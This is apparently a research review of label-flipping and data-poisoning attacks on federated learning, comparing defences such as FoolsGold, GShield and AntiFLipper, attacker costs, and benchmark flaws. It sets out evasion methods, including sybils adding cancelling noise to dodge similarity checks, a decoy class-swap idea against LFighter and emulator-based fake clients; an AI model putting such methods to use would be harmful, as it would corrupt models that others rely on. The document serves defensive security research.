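$$\text{weight}_i = \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

Fung and colleagues set $\kappa = 1$ in their experiments. A client then gets no weight if $\alpha_i$ is below about 0.38 and full weight if it is above about 0.62. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to an honest client, the sybils get no weight and the honest client gets full weight. But two honest clients with a similarity of 0.7 would also get no weight if a third client resembled neither of them.

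The same researchers extended their tests two years later in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*. When each honest client held data for one digit, FoolsGold kept the success rate of the 1-to-7 flip low against up to nine sybils. Plain averaging, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean failed as the number of sybils grew, even though Multi-Krum received the exact number of attackers. FoolsGold also resisted the attack with 990 sybils and ten honest clients. Most of these experiments ran FoolsGold without its update history or its extra weight on important parameters, which Fung and colleagues tested separately.

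FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because a lone malicious client has no other attacker to resemble. In one such test on network traffic, it wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a method that defends against small numbers of attackers, such as Multi-Krum.

The 2020 paper also sorts sybils by the data they use. "Clones" train on identical data, "act-alikes" train on different data, and "clowns" send made-up updates. The sybils in the 1-to-7 tests were clones. Fake accounts that a spammer fills with the same mail would also be clones, but hijacked mailboxes contain different mail and are act-alikes. Their updates should resemble each other less, so the clone results may overstate how well the defence works against them.

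### Departures from normal behaviour

GShield, by Sameera and colleagues, learns what similarity between honest clients looks like before judging anyone. Training starts with a few "safe rounds", in which the method assumes that there are no attackers. In each of them, the server splits the clients into two groups according to the similarity of their last-layer gradients. It keeps the larger, denser group and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarity scores. Later, it accepts a client with score $s_i$ only if

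$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where $z$ is a chosen limit. The server therefore rejects clients that are unusually similar as well as those that are unusually different.

The experiments used 50 clients with uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), and the server combined updates from half of them in each round. Between 5% and 25% of the clients were malicious, and these joined only after the safe rounds. The table gives source-class recall with 25% malicious clients, next to the best result among Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

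| Dataset | GShield, 5 safe rounds | Best other defence | GShield, 15 safe rounds | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 76.8% | 0.2% | 62.3% | 2.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 83.7% | 59.9% | 91.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% | 88.8% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| EMNIST digits | 97.9% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 86.9% |

GShield leads in every case, by margins ranging from 0.3 to 77 points. Extending the clean start from five to 15 safe rounds doesn't reliably help it, since recall fell on two datasets.

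Some of the other defences' results are erratic. On CIC-Darknet2020 with five safe rounds, recall with the median defence was 35.3% when 5% of clients were malicious and 79.9% when 10% were. More attackers should not make a defence work better, so chance probably accounts for large differences in this table. According to the paper's abstract, GShield improves accuracy on the targeted class by 43% to 65%. Those figures match GShield's lead, in percentage points, over the best and worst of the other defences in one row of results, for this dataset with 5% malicious clients.

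AntiFLipper, by Rahman and colleagues, turns the accuracy that clients report for the global model into trust scores, since a model trained mostly on true labels should do badly on false ones. Every client starts with a score of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients, and the server changes the score $\tau_j$ in each round:

$$\tau_j \leftarrow \tau_j \pm 0.1\,(\bar{a} - a_j)^2$$

Here $a_j$ is the client's accuracy and $\bar{a}$ is the average. The score rises if the client's accuracy is above average and falls if it is below. The server then rescales the scores to sum to one and uses them as weights. It permanently excludes a client once the client's score has been below 0.0005 in six rounds.

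Rahman and colleagues tested this with 100 clients on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. The server took 9 to 11 rounds on MNIST and 15 to 18 on CIFAR-10 to find every malicious client, and it excluded no honest ones. Combining the updates took the server 3 milliseconds per round on MNIST, against about 120 for LFighter, though each client does roughly 11% more computation to check the model.

The attack in these tests was much easier to notice than a source-to-target flip. All malicious clients, 40% of the total, swapped all ten classes in pairs, so all their labels were false. If they had relabelled only one of ten equally common classes, their accuracy could have fallen at most 10 points below that of honest clients.

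If honest clients are equally accurate, the paper's formula implies that the server would then need at least 34 rounds to exclude the attackers from the MNIST federation. It would need more than 150 rounds in the CIFAR-10 federation, but training lasted only 100. By the end, the attackers' combined weight would still have been about 14%, down from 40%. The accuracy gap could be larger in a spam filter, where an attacker's mailbox with 40% spam could score 40 points below an honest one.

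### What the server has to see and know

A threat model usually lists what the attacker can do, but these results depend just as much on what the defender can do.

| Defence | Inspects individual updates? | Attackers allowed for or tested | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues' projection | Yes | 2% to 20% tested | A suspected source class, or one analysis per class |
| FoolsGold | Yes | Any number | Honest updates that differ from each other |
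| LFighter | Yes | Up to half of the clients that hold the source class | Rough knowledge of how uneven the data are |
| GShield | Yes | 5% to 25% tested | No attackers in the first rounds |
| AntiFLipper | No | 40% tested | Accuracy reports that attackers cannot fake |

The first four defences cannot be used with secure aggregation in their present form, because the server receives only the sum of the updates. Fung and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the federation does not use secure aggregation. The mail provider would have to choose between hiding each user's update from itself and finding out which accounts are mislabelling spam.

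AntiFLipper needs only the combined model and one number from each client. In principle, the protected software on the phone could apply the trust weight before encrypting the update, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this. The accuracy reports also reveal some information about each client's data. Rahman and colleagues point to another approach, by Shen and colleagues, which combines secure aggregation with homomorphic encryption (a way of computing on encrypted data) but requires more computation.

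To keep its history, FoolsGold also requires the server to recognise returning clients. Sybils can prevent this by leaving and rejoining under new names. In a federation of a million phones, most honest clients take part at most once, so the server has hardly any history to add up.

None of the five defences needs clean validation data on the server. Some other methods do, such as FLTrust, which uses a small, correctly labelled dataset as a reference. A mail provider could label some of its own messages, but they might not include much Portuguese spam. Jebreel and colleagues argue that collecting representative data conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. Having validation data also doesn't guarantee protection, as Fung and colleagues report that sybils easily beat RONI, an older defence that relies on such data.

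The number of attackers matters most for general rules such as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, which need it as a setting. The newer defences don't need that setting, but they still assume some limits on the attackers. LFighter, for instance, treats the smaller or more uniform group as malicious, which becomes unsafe if attackers are the majority of clients whose data includes the source class.

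GShield needs the first rounds of training to be free of spammers, which is hard to guarantee in a system that anyone can join. If a spammer already has accounts when training begins, updates from those accounts may help define what counts as normal. In the experiments, spammers always arrived after the safe rounds, so GShield wasn't tested without a clean start.

Rahman and colleagues describe FedAlign (2026) as a defence that checks gradients, accuracy and data distributions together. Combining these signals can reveal behaviour that a single accuracy value misses, but the server again has to inspect updates or collect extra statistics.

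### Why honest clients can look malicious

Imagine one mailbox that receives no spam and another whose owner marks all spam as legitimate. In both mailboxes, every label is "legitimate".

The output layer has a constant for each class, called the bias, which it adds to the class's score. Averaging $\delta_i$ over a client's examples gives the gradient for that constant:

$$\text{bias gradient for class } i = \text{average } p_i - \text{share of labels that are } i$$

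An untrained filter gives every message a 50% probability of being spam. Both mailboxes then produce a gradient of 0.5 for "spam" and −0.5 for "legitimate", so a defence can't use these two numbers to tell them apart. Suppose that later in training the filter gives a spam probability of 95% to real spam and 5% to other mail. The honest mailbox now produces a gradient of 0.05 for "spam". If 40% of the malicious mailbox is really spam, it produces 0.41.

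The gap therefore grows as the model improves, but it shrinks if the attack succeeds, because the model then gives real spam a lower probability of being spam. The layer's other parameters add information about message content, but this information separates classes less clearly when their content is similar.

Uneven data also produces many harmless differences between updates, which the server must distinguish from an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues' projection keeps the two directions in which updates vary most, and those may reflect the clients' class mixes instead of the attack. LFighter may discard an honest minority of clients whose mail is similar. GShield may omit that minority from the baseline of normal behaviour it builds during the safe rounds, then reject it for the rest of training. AntiFLipper lowers its trust in any client whose data the model classifies poorly. Rahman and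 colleagues acknowledge that an honest client with very unusual data can look like a label flipper.

The table gives a rough comparison from their experiments. It shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all 100 rounds, when 40% of clients swap the labels of all classes in pairs. The uneven split uses a Dirichlet parameter of 1.

| Method | Even split | Uneven split | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
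| Federated averaging | 47.21% | 50.95% | +3.74 |
| Tolpegin and colleagues' projection | 70.28% | 53.58% | −16.70 |
| FoolsGold | 70.13% | 56.01% | −14.12 |
| LFighter | 69.96% | 64.58% | −5.38 |
| AntiFLipper | 70.09% | 68.23% | −1.86 |

On evenly split data, the four defences were within half a point of each other, but on uneven data they were up to 15 points apart, and the projection was barely better than no defence. The comparison includes no run without an attack, so part of each drop from even to uneven data may come from the uneven data alone. Plain averaging did better on uneven data than on even data, which suggests that differences of a few points could be chance.

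A Dirichlet parameter of 1 also makes the data split only moderately uneven. LFighter lost accuracy on the most uneven splits that Peng and colleagues tested, even without an attack, and AntiFLipper may not keep its lead on such splits.

FoolsGold performs poorly when clients have similar data as well as when their data is uneven. In Rahman and colleagues' test on evenly split MNIST, its accuracy was 0.36%, which can hardly be accidental when random guessing would give 10%. FoolsGold probably removed the honest clients because they were so similar, and the model learned the attackers' swapped labels. Rahman and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's 3.58% accuracy on uneven MNIST data to differences between honest clients, but that doesn't explain the lower accuracy on the even split. Jebreel and colleagues also found an attack success rate close to 100% under FoolsGold on evenly split MNIST.

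This seems to contradict the results of Fung and colleagues, who varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class each to a uniform sample of all classes. With ten honest clients and five sybils, the attack's success rate never exceeded 0.3% on MNIST or 1.2% on a set of faces. A difference in training may explain the conflict. In Fung and colleagues' experiments, clients sent an update after each batch of 50 images, so random variation between batches made honest updates look different from one another. In the other two studies, clients went through all their data three times before sending an update, which averages out much of this variation.

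Giving each client a single class can also be ideal for FoolsGold or very bad for it, depending on how many honest clients share each class. In Fung and colleagues' one-digit-per-client tests, no two honest clients held the same digit. When Jebreel and colleagues split MNIST among 100 clients with one digit each, about ten honest clients shared each digit, and FoolsGold penalised them for resembling each other.

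### Attackers who know the defence

All the results so far describe attackers who ignore the defence. An adaptive attacker would study the defence and change the attack to get around it. FoolsGold is the only one of these five defences whose designers tested it against adaptive attackers.

Fung and colleagues considered four strategies. The sybils could mix correct and poisoned data, vary their batch sizes, add noise to their updates, or send poisoned updates only occasionally. The noise strategy is the most elaborate. Two sybils with malicious updates $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree on a noise vector $\zeta$ and send

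$$v_1 = a_1 + \zeta, \qquad v_2 = a_2 - \zeta$$

The noise cancels when the server adds the updates, so the poison arrives intact, but the two updates look less alike. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the same vector $a$, and $\zeta$ is perpendicular to it, their similarity is

$$\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|\zeta\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|\zeta\|^2}$$

The similarity between the sybils' updates falls to zero when the noise vector is as long as the poison vector. FoolsGold's update history can make the similarity visible again if the sybils draw new noise each round, because the poison adds up faster than random noise does. In this idealised case, the similarity of the totals after $T$ rounds is $(T-1)/(T+1)$, or 0.67 after five rounds. Sybils that reused the same noise every round would avoid this increase.

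FoolsGold's other protection is to compare mainly the parameters that influence predictions, so that sybils can't disguise themselves by adding noise to parameters that hardly matter. Fung and colleagues, who designed FoolsGold, conclude in the 2020 paper that it can defend against the coordinated attacks they also designed, but a determined opponent might find better ones.

A label-only attacker can't add noise to an update or change the batch size, so the tests with different data mixes are the closest to its situation. Fung and colleagues conclude from these tests that an attacker can't defeat FoolsGold just by changing the mix of data its sybils hold. But the conflicting results on evenly split MNIST suggest that in some federations a label-only attacker may not need to adapt.

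The published tests of the projection, LFighter, GShield and AntiFLipper cover only fixed attacks. Rahman and colleagues varied the timing, but on schedules that were set in advance and did not respond to the trust scores. In one test the attack began halfway through training, and in another the malicious clients poisoned their data once every 15 rounds. Accuracy stayed above 96% on MNIST and above 70% on CIFAR-10.

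Rahman and colleagues discuss attackers who relabel only some of their examples to keep their accuracy close to the average, but did not test such attackers or work out how much damage they could do. A spammer could try this without technical skill by marking only one brand's spam as legitimate and labelling the rest correctly.

LFighter might be vulnerable to a decoy, because it examines only the two classes with the largest gradients in each round. An attacker who wants dogs classified as cats could have some clients swap the labels of cars and trucks, hoping that the server groups clients by their gradients for those classes instead. If this worked, the server would exclude the decoy clients and keep the ones that label dogs as cats. The attack needs only false labels, but Jebreel and colleagues' 2022 experiments did not test it, because every attacker flipped the same pair of classes.

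## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far require the attacker to control 10% to 40% of all clients. That is one to four clients in a ten-client simulation, but 100 to 400 million phones in a federation the size of Gboard, which has about a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that no realistic attacker could control so many, and proposed parameter ranges for experiments meant to resemble production systems.

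| Setting | Proposed range | Earlier work on untargeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in a cross-device federation | 1,000 to 10 billion | 50 to 100 |
| Clients in a cross-silo federation | 2 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Clients per round | A small fraction of devices, or all organisations | All |
| Malicious share, data poisoning | At most 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | At most 0.01% | 20% to 50% |
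| Average examples per honest device | 50 to 1,000 | Not studied for devices |
| Examples per data poisoner | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

The ranges come from the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Google's description of its own system in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), and expert discussion at a Google workshop. Two of the four authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google. People who run such a system know it better than outsiders, but they also benefit if it looks safe. The upper limits on malicious clients are informed estimates rather than counts of compromised phones.

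### What a malicious phone costs

A model poisoner has to break into each device. Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways to do this at scale: buying phones for about $25 each and removing their protections, renting an existing botnet, or hijacking a popular app. The attacker then has to hide from anti-malware and anti-abuse services and may need skilled engineers to keep up with changes in the app. The attacker could use the same access to steal passwords, commit ad fraud or spread ransomware.

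At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost $6.25 billion, excluding wages. These costs make the low ceilings plausible for Gboard. But because the ceilings are percentages and the attacker pays per phone, a given ceiling costs less to reach in a smaller federation. In a federation of 10,000 devices, which is also within the proposed range, 0.1% is ten phones, or $250. For $25,000, an attacker could add 1,000 phones and control 9% of the enlarged federation.

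An attacker may not need real phones. *MPAF* (2022) points out that one computer can run many copies of an Android emulator, each posing as a separate client under the attacker's full control. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) makes the same argument, and its co-author Amir Houmansadr also co-wrote the paper that proposed the 0.1% ceiling. Both papers consider model poisoning, but a spammer could also run the unmodified mail app in each emulator and use its buttons to mislabel messages.

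Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this attacker by assuming that the provider already blocks fake accounts. They write that if someone can operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. The disagreement is mostly about how well a given federation checks its clients. Where the server admits emulators, the cost of phones is no reason to expect the share of malicious clients to be as low as 0.1%.

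### Simulated attacks within these ranges

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their ranges on three datasets. They divided FEMNIST, with 62 classes of handwritten characters, among 34,000 clients and selected 50 per round. CIFAR-10 had 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, had 5,000. Both used 25 clients per round. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

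| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% data poisoners | 0.01% model poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The main text gives different figures for FEMNIST: accuracy is 82.3% without an attack, about 5 points lower with data poisoners, and about 2 points lower with model poisoners. Which attack is worse also differs between the two versions. The CIFAR-10 column for model poisoners is also a problem because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. The simulation presumably set the share some other way, for example by drawing malicious participants again in each round.

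The data poisoners in these runs were stronger than the proposed ranges allow. On FEMNIST, each held 20,000 examples, about 1,000 times as many as an honest client. The attacker pooled the malicious clients' data, added copies with random noise to reach that number, and relabelled everything. An attacker who can only change labels could not do this. The attack weakened as the poisoned datasets shrank, so Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend capping the data each client may contribute.

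With robust aggregation rules, no attack within the ranges reduced accuracy by more than about one point. Norm bounding protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and it needs much less computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons for a round of 5,000 phones. In a longer, 5,000-round test with 0.1% model poisoners, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding.

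All these results use the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which leaves out most of the damage from model poisoning under plain averaging. In that attack, the malicious client multiplies its update by an enormous number, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that selecting one such client is enough to stop all further learning. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, there is a 92% chance that it selects at least one malicious client. Most runs would therefore end with a ruined model, even if an earlier version had reached 73.4% accuracy. A provider that keeps old versions could go back to one of them, but this is a weaker kind of safety than is implied by the paper's claim that plain averaging "converges with high accuracy".

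### Why the targeted case remains open

The simulated data poisoners changed the labels of every class, and the experiments measured overall accuracy. Neither choice fits an attack by a spammer who wants one class misclassified. Suppose FEMNIST's 62 classes were equally common and the model classified 83.4% of each correctly. If it then misclassified every example of one class and its accuracy on the others didn't change, overall accuracy would fall by 1.3 points. On Purchase, which has 100 classes, the same failure would lower it by 0.9 points. A targeted attack could therefore succeed completely and still lower overall accuracy by less than the 2 points that the paper treats as minor.

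Shejwalkar and colleagues write in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with state-of-the-art defences, whereas untargeted label flipping fails even without a defence. They cite earlier work on unusual inputs for the backdoor claim.

Still, a malicious share of 0.1% is probably too small to change how the model labels a common class. If the attacker's clients have ordinary data, they hold 0.1% of the source-class examples. In the idealised calculation for a model that fits the combined data, mislabelling those examples changes only predictions in which the source class had a probability below 50.05%, which is practically a tie.

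A rare class is more vulnerable. If only 900 honest mailboxes out of a million receive spam for a certain brand of watch, a spammer with 1,000 accounts has 0.1% of the clients but could hold more than half of the examples. In the same calculation, the model would then classify even clear cases as legitimate mail. Allowing clients extra data also helps the attacker. In rounds of 50 clients, malicious clients that make up 0.1% of the federation but hold 100 times the usual amount of data would together have an average weight of about 3.3% under federated averaging.

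Backdoor experiments also suggest that the share of malicious clients is, by itself, a poor guide to an attack's success. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) compares malicious shares of 0.1% and 1% in a federation of 5,600 clients that classifies text sentiment. For two existing attacks, having ten times as many malicious clients changed the results only modestly, whether the clients' data were similar or very uneven. This finding may not carry over to attacks on a common source class such as spam, because honest clients hold plenty of ordinary spam but rarely hold examples that contradict a backdoor.

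### The dispute over realistic shares

Later researchers have not settled on the 2022 ceilings.

| Work | Malicious share | Reason given or use made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) | At most 0.1%, or 0.01% for model poisoning | Surveys, expert discussion and the cost of devices |
| *BadSampler* (2024) | The 2022 ranges | Adopted as production settings |
| *Partner in Crime* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) | Below 33%, tested at 5% to 30% | Byzantine fault tolerance |
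| *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) | 1% to 10% | The cost of running a botnet |
| *XFED* (2026) | 1% to 30% | Tested range |

Sun and colleagues say that their limit of 33% represents real attackers better because it follows the Byzantine fault tolerance model. That model comes from a different problem, in which a group of computers exchange messages to agree on a value. In its classic form, they can do this reliably only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. The threshold describes what a protocol can withstand, not how many phones an attacker can compromise. A third of Gboard's installations would be more than 300 million phones. In a BoTPA experiment with 20 clients, however, the smallest share tested, 5%, is a single client, which is a reasonable model of 20 companies with one dishonest member.

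*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* uses the same botnet costs as Shejwalkar and colleagues but arrives at attacker shares 10 to 100 times higher than the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning. This may be partly because its simulation has 100 clients, so a single attacker is already 1% of them and a share of 0.1% cannot be simulated.

The paper's results show that an attack's success depends on more than the share of malicious clients. The experiments compare idealised federations with more realistic ones, in which clients are chosen at random and differ in their data, computing power and connections. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one backdoor attack stayed effective under the realistic conditions and three others did much worse. Several attacks still succeeded on film reviews, news articles and CIFAR-10. Adding attackers did not always make an attack more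 successful, and on Purchase one attack reached a high success rate only at a share of malicious clients where ordinary accuracy collapsed. The software also includes a label-flipping attack, but the paper omits the results for it and for the other untargeted attacks.

*BadSampler* (2024), an attack paper, adopts the 2022 ranges, but *XFED* exceeds them. It simulates a federation of 10,000 clients, with 1% selected per round, and gives the attacker up to 30% of the clients. Against a defence called SignGuard, its model poisoning attack lowered accuracy on Purchase by 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious and by 73 points at 20%. Even 5% means 500 compromised devices, while the 2022 ceilings would allow 10 for data poisoning and one for model poisoning in a federation of this size.

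### When one organisation is a tenth of the federation

In a federation of ten hospitals, a single dishonest or compromised hospital makes up 10% of the participants. Recent deployments are even smaller. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that links three US nuclear weapons laboratories and another that links four supercomputers at three other national laboratories. One laboratory is 33% of the first federation, and one supercomputer is 25% of the second. The first has already trained models on proprietary data at its three laboratories.

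Both federations train language models instead of classifiers, but the second shows how much a federation can depend on one member. Kotevska and colleagues gave each site different chemistry tasks, such as reactions at one and predicting molecular properties at another. After eight rounds, the shared model did better than any site's own model. If a federation training a classifier divided its data this way, one site might hold every example of the source class, and no other site would have correct labels to counteract its false ones.

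Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unrealistic in federations of organisations, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software, and breaking into one of them risks criminal liability. They simulated data poisoning in a federation of 50 organisations, with customers rather than the organisations themselves supplying the false data. False data from a small share of customers had no noticeable effect, even under plain averaging, whether those customers were spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few.

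That experiment doesn't cover an employee who mislabels one class throughout an organisation's records, or a faulty labelling program that does the same by accident. Contracts don't rule out such cases either. Kotevska and colleagues recommend controls on who can connect, what information can leave a site and where code can run. An employee with a valid login who changes labels before training would pass all three. Their checklist also includes validated data. Validation could expose the false labels if it included comparing a sample with an independent source, such as a second doctor's diagnosis.

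### False reports to Gmail

The clearest documented case of real attackers poisoning labels comes from Gmail. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This was not federated learning, because the reports went to Google, which already held the mail and could compare the two. The case shows that spammers have a motive for a source-to-target flip and are willing to attempt it on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of how well the attack works, because Bursztein doesn't report how many accounts took part or how much spam got through as a result.

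This evidence also weakens the argument that the expense of breaking into phones limits poisoning. Someone who files false reports needs accounts, not control of a device's software, and Bursztein describes active black markets for accounts and internet addresses. He also reports attempts to use feedback systems against competitors, which resemble the reverse label flip, from legitimate mail to spam.

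Bursztein recommends three protections against false reports:

- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply.
- Compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before release.
- Require each new classifier to pass a test on a curated set of attacks and normal content.

A federated mail provider could still use the second and third defences, because both test the finished model. The first would be harder to apply. The app could easily cap the number of examples per phone, but the server would also have to detect that a thousand phones belong to one group.

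### Federated deployments in 2024–2026

*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google's applications include next-word prediction and emoji suggestions in Gboard. An attacker has less to gain from making Gboard suggest the wrong emoji than from making a spam filter accept the attacker's mail.

Few software packages for federated learning include defences against poisoning. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 packages and finds no such defence in 11. The other three offer aggregation rules such as Krum. Several of the 14 are only simulators, and companies may add private defences, so the list does not show what deployed systems use.

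*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Gboard that affects the threat model. In the new production system, phones no longer compute updates. They encrypt their training examples and upload them to Google's servers, where isolated hardware decrypts the data and trains the model. The hardware releases the data only to programs that Google has published in advance, so Google's staff cannot read the examples. Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on control over data instead of where the computation happens.

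Phones in this system send no updates, so the change rules out Byzantine clients, which could send arbitrary ones. A reprogrammed phone can still poison the data by uploading false labels or invented examples. Client-side enclaves have a similar limit. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, in which the server can verify the code that each client ran, but correct code can still train on false labels.

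In the new system, the server collects all the data before training and can use each phone's contribution equally often, so a data poisoner no longer depends on being selected in the last few rounds. Differential privacy limits how much any one phone's data can change the model, so it protects much better against a single attacker than against a thousand acting together. In principle, the published program could also cap contributions or check for suspicious labels inside the isolated hardware, without showing the data to anyone.

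### No confirmed federated attack

A brief search of research preprints found no confirmed case of label poisoning in a live federated system. The search did not cover news reports or incident databases, which may contain one. Even if a thorough search found no cases, there could be several explanations.

Attackers may not have tried to poison deployed models, because the best-known federated systems offer little profit and other crimes pay better. They may also have tried and failed, or succeeded without anybody noticing. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out that developers are less able to detect poisoning when they can't see the training data. A company that finds an attack may also prefer not to disclose it.

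If one in twenty attacks became public, an illustrative rate, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten attacks would become public. The lack of known incidents is stronger evidence against attacks that visibly ruin a popular product than against a small attack that makes a filter pass a single brand's spam.

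## Which attacks and defences can be fairly compared

There is no confirmed attack on a live federation, so anyone choosing a defence has to rely on published experiments. Their results often conflict, as they do for FoolsGold on evenly split MNIST. Several groups have tried to remove differences in method by running many attacks and defences under the same settings.

### Studies that re-run many methods

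*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that propose defences. Close to half gave every client a similar mix of data, and about 30% drew most of their conclusions from MNIST alone. Almost 40% tested only attacks that Khan and colleagues class as simple, such as label flipping, random noise and updates with reversed signs.

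To show what such choices can hide, they ran a strong model poisoning attack against the trimmed mean with a malicious share of 20%. Accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, but from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would have made the trimmed mean look robust, mostly because the task is easy.

A follow-up, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), adds that only 24% of the 50 papers simulated cross-device federations and only 4% reported how results differed between clients.

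Both studies consider only untargeted attacks and measure them mainly by overall accuracy. Their conclusion that label flipping is weak is therefore hard to apply to a source-to-target attack, which can succeed without lowering overall accuracy much.

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They used two datasets, two training algorithms and two data splits, for a total of 2,040 settings. All clients took part in every round. In FedSGD, each client sends the result of a single short training step. In the other algorithm, which they call FedOpt, clients train for longer and the server averages the results with equal weights.

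One of the 15 attacks is a targeted form of label flipping, so at most 136 of the 2,040 settings test a source-to-target flip. Even these may not, because Zhang and colleagues do not name the class pair, and their description would also fit an attack that gives every poisoned image the same label. Their data attacks usually poison 20 images in each batch of 64, but with evenly split data, such a batch contains only about six images of any one class.

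Averaged over the defences, label flipping succeeded 26.6% of the time on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, while BadNets, a simple trigger backdoor, succeeded 73.3% and 74.2% of the time. An attacker couldn't use these figures to choose between the two attacks, because BadNets works only on inputs that carry the trigger.

The 9.1% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often an unattacked model makes the same error. The unattacked CIFAR-10 models misclassified about 29% of images, or 3.2% for each wrong class if the errors were evenly spread. But Tolpegin and colleagues' unattacked model classified 20% of dogs as cats, so a rate of 9.1% for that pair would not be evidence of an attack.

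The other recent benchmarks, such as *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, focus on backdoors. *BackFed*, a 2026 benchmark, reviewed the official software for several backdoor attacks and found errors that inflated the attacks' reported success. Two published results may therefore differ because of a bug. The field's common benchmarks contain almost no evidence about source-to-target flipping, apart from the 136 uncertain settings.

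### What has to match

Two results can be fairly compared if their experiments match in the attacker's goal, the measure of success, what the attacker can change, what it knows, the share of malicious clients, how clients come to take part, and how the data are split.

To compare two attacks, an experimenter should run both against the same defence in the same federation. When comparing two defences, the experimenter should keep the attacker's goal and resources the same but let it adapt its actions to each defence. An experimenter can also fairly change one of the seven things to measure its effect, as Sun and colleagues did when they gave the same malicious clients first plain and then boosted labels.

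Even experiments within a common benchmark can differ in more than the factor being compared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model poisoning does more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt, and they attribute this to how the two algorithms combine updates. But their settings appear to give the attacker 24 of 50 clients (48%) under FedSGD and only 4 of 20 (20%) under FedOpt. The larger malicious share could by itself explain the greater damage under FedSGD.

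Identical settings aren't always fair either. In the same benchmark, FoolsGold produced no results on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't suit the task and the program failed. Zhang and colleagues also used a lower learning rate for some defences that learned slowly on uneven data. A fair test requires tuning each method with equal effort, using only information that a real server would have.

A fair comparison also depends on the defenders' resources. FLTrust needs clean reference data, which in this benchmark came from the same distribution as the clients' data. If FLTrust beats Krum, which has no such data, the clean data could explain the result more than the quality of its aggregation rule does.

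### When a test against a stronger attacker is enough

A defence that stops a Byzantine attacker should, it seems, also stop a label flipper, who can do less. This is true only under certain conditions. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of everything the weaker attacker can do, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of everything the stronger attacker can do, and $H(a)$ the harm that action $a$ causes despite the defence. If $\mathcal{W}$ is contained in $\mathcal{S}$, then

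$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{W}} H(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{S}} H(a)$$

An experiment measures $H(a)$ only for the attacks tried, which may do much less harm than the maximum on the right. Passing a test against a stronger attacker shows that a defence is safe against a weaker one only if the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, $H$ measures the harm the weaker attacker wants to cause, and the test found the worst case.

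The toy calculation with five clients shows how the last condition can fail. Multi-Krum recovered the exact honest mean when the fifth client sent −10, but not when it sent 0.6, which a Byzantine client could also send. An experimenter who tested only −10 would have called the rule safe against any update and missed the mild shift that false labels can cause.

An attack and a defence can also concern different goals. A defence might provably limit the loss of overall accuracy to one percentage point, whatever the malicious clients send, but a targeted attacker could still seriously damage accuracy on one class. Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificates avoid this problem because they cover individual predictions, whatever the attacker's goal.

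Evidence that a defence fails carries over more easily to other threat models. If plain label flipping reliably gets past a defence, any attacker who can relabel the same data can get past it too. One working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, so evaluators don't need to search for the worst case.

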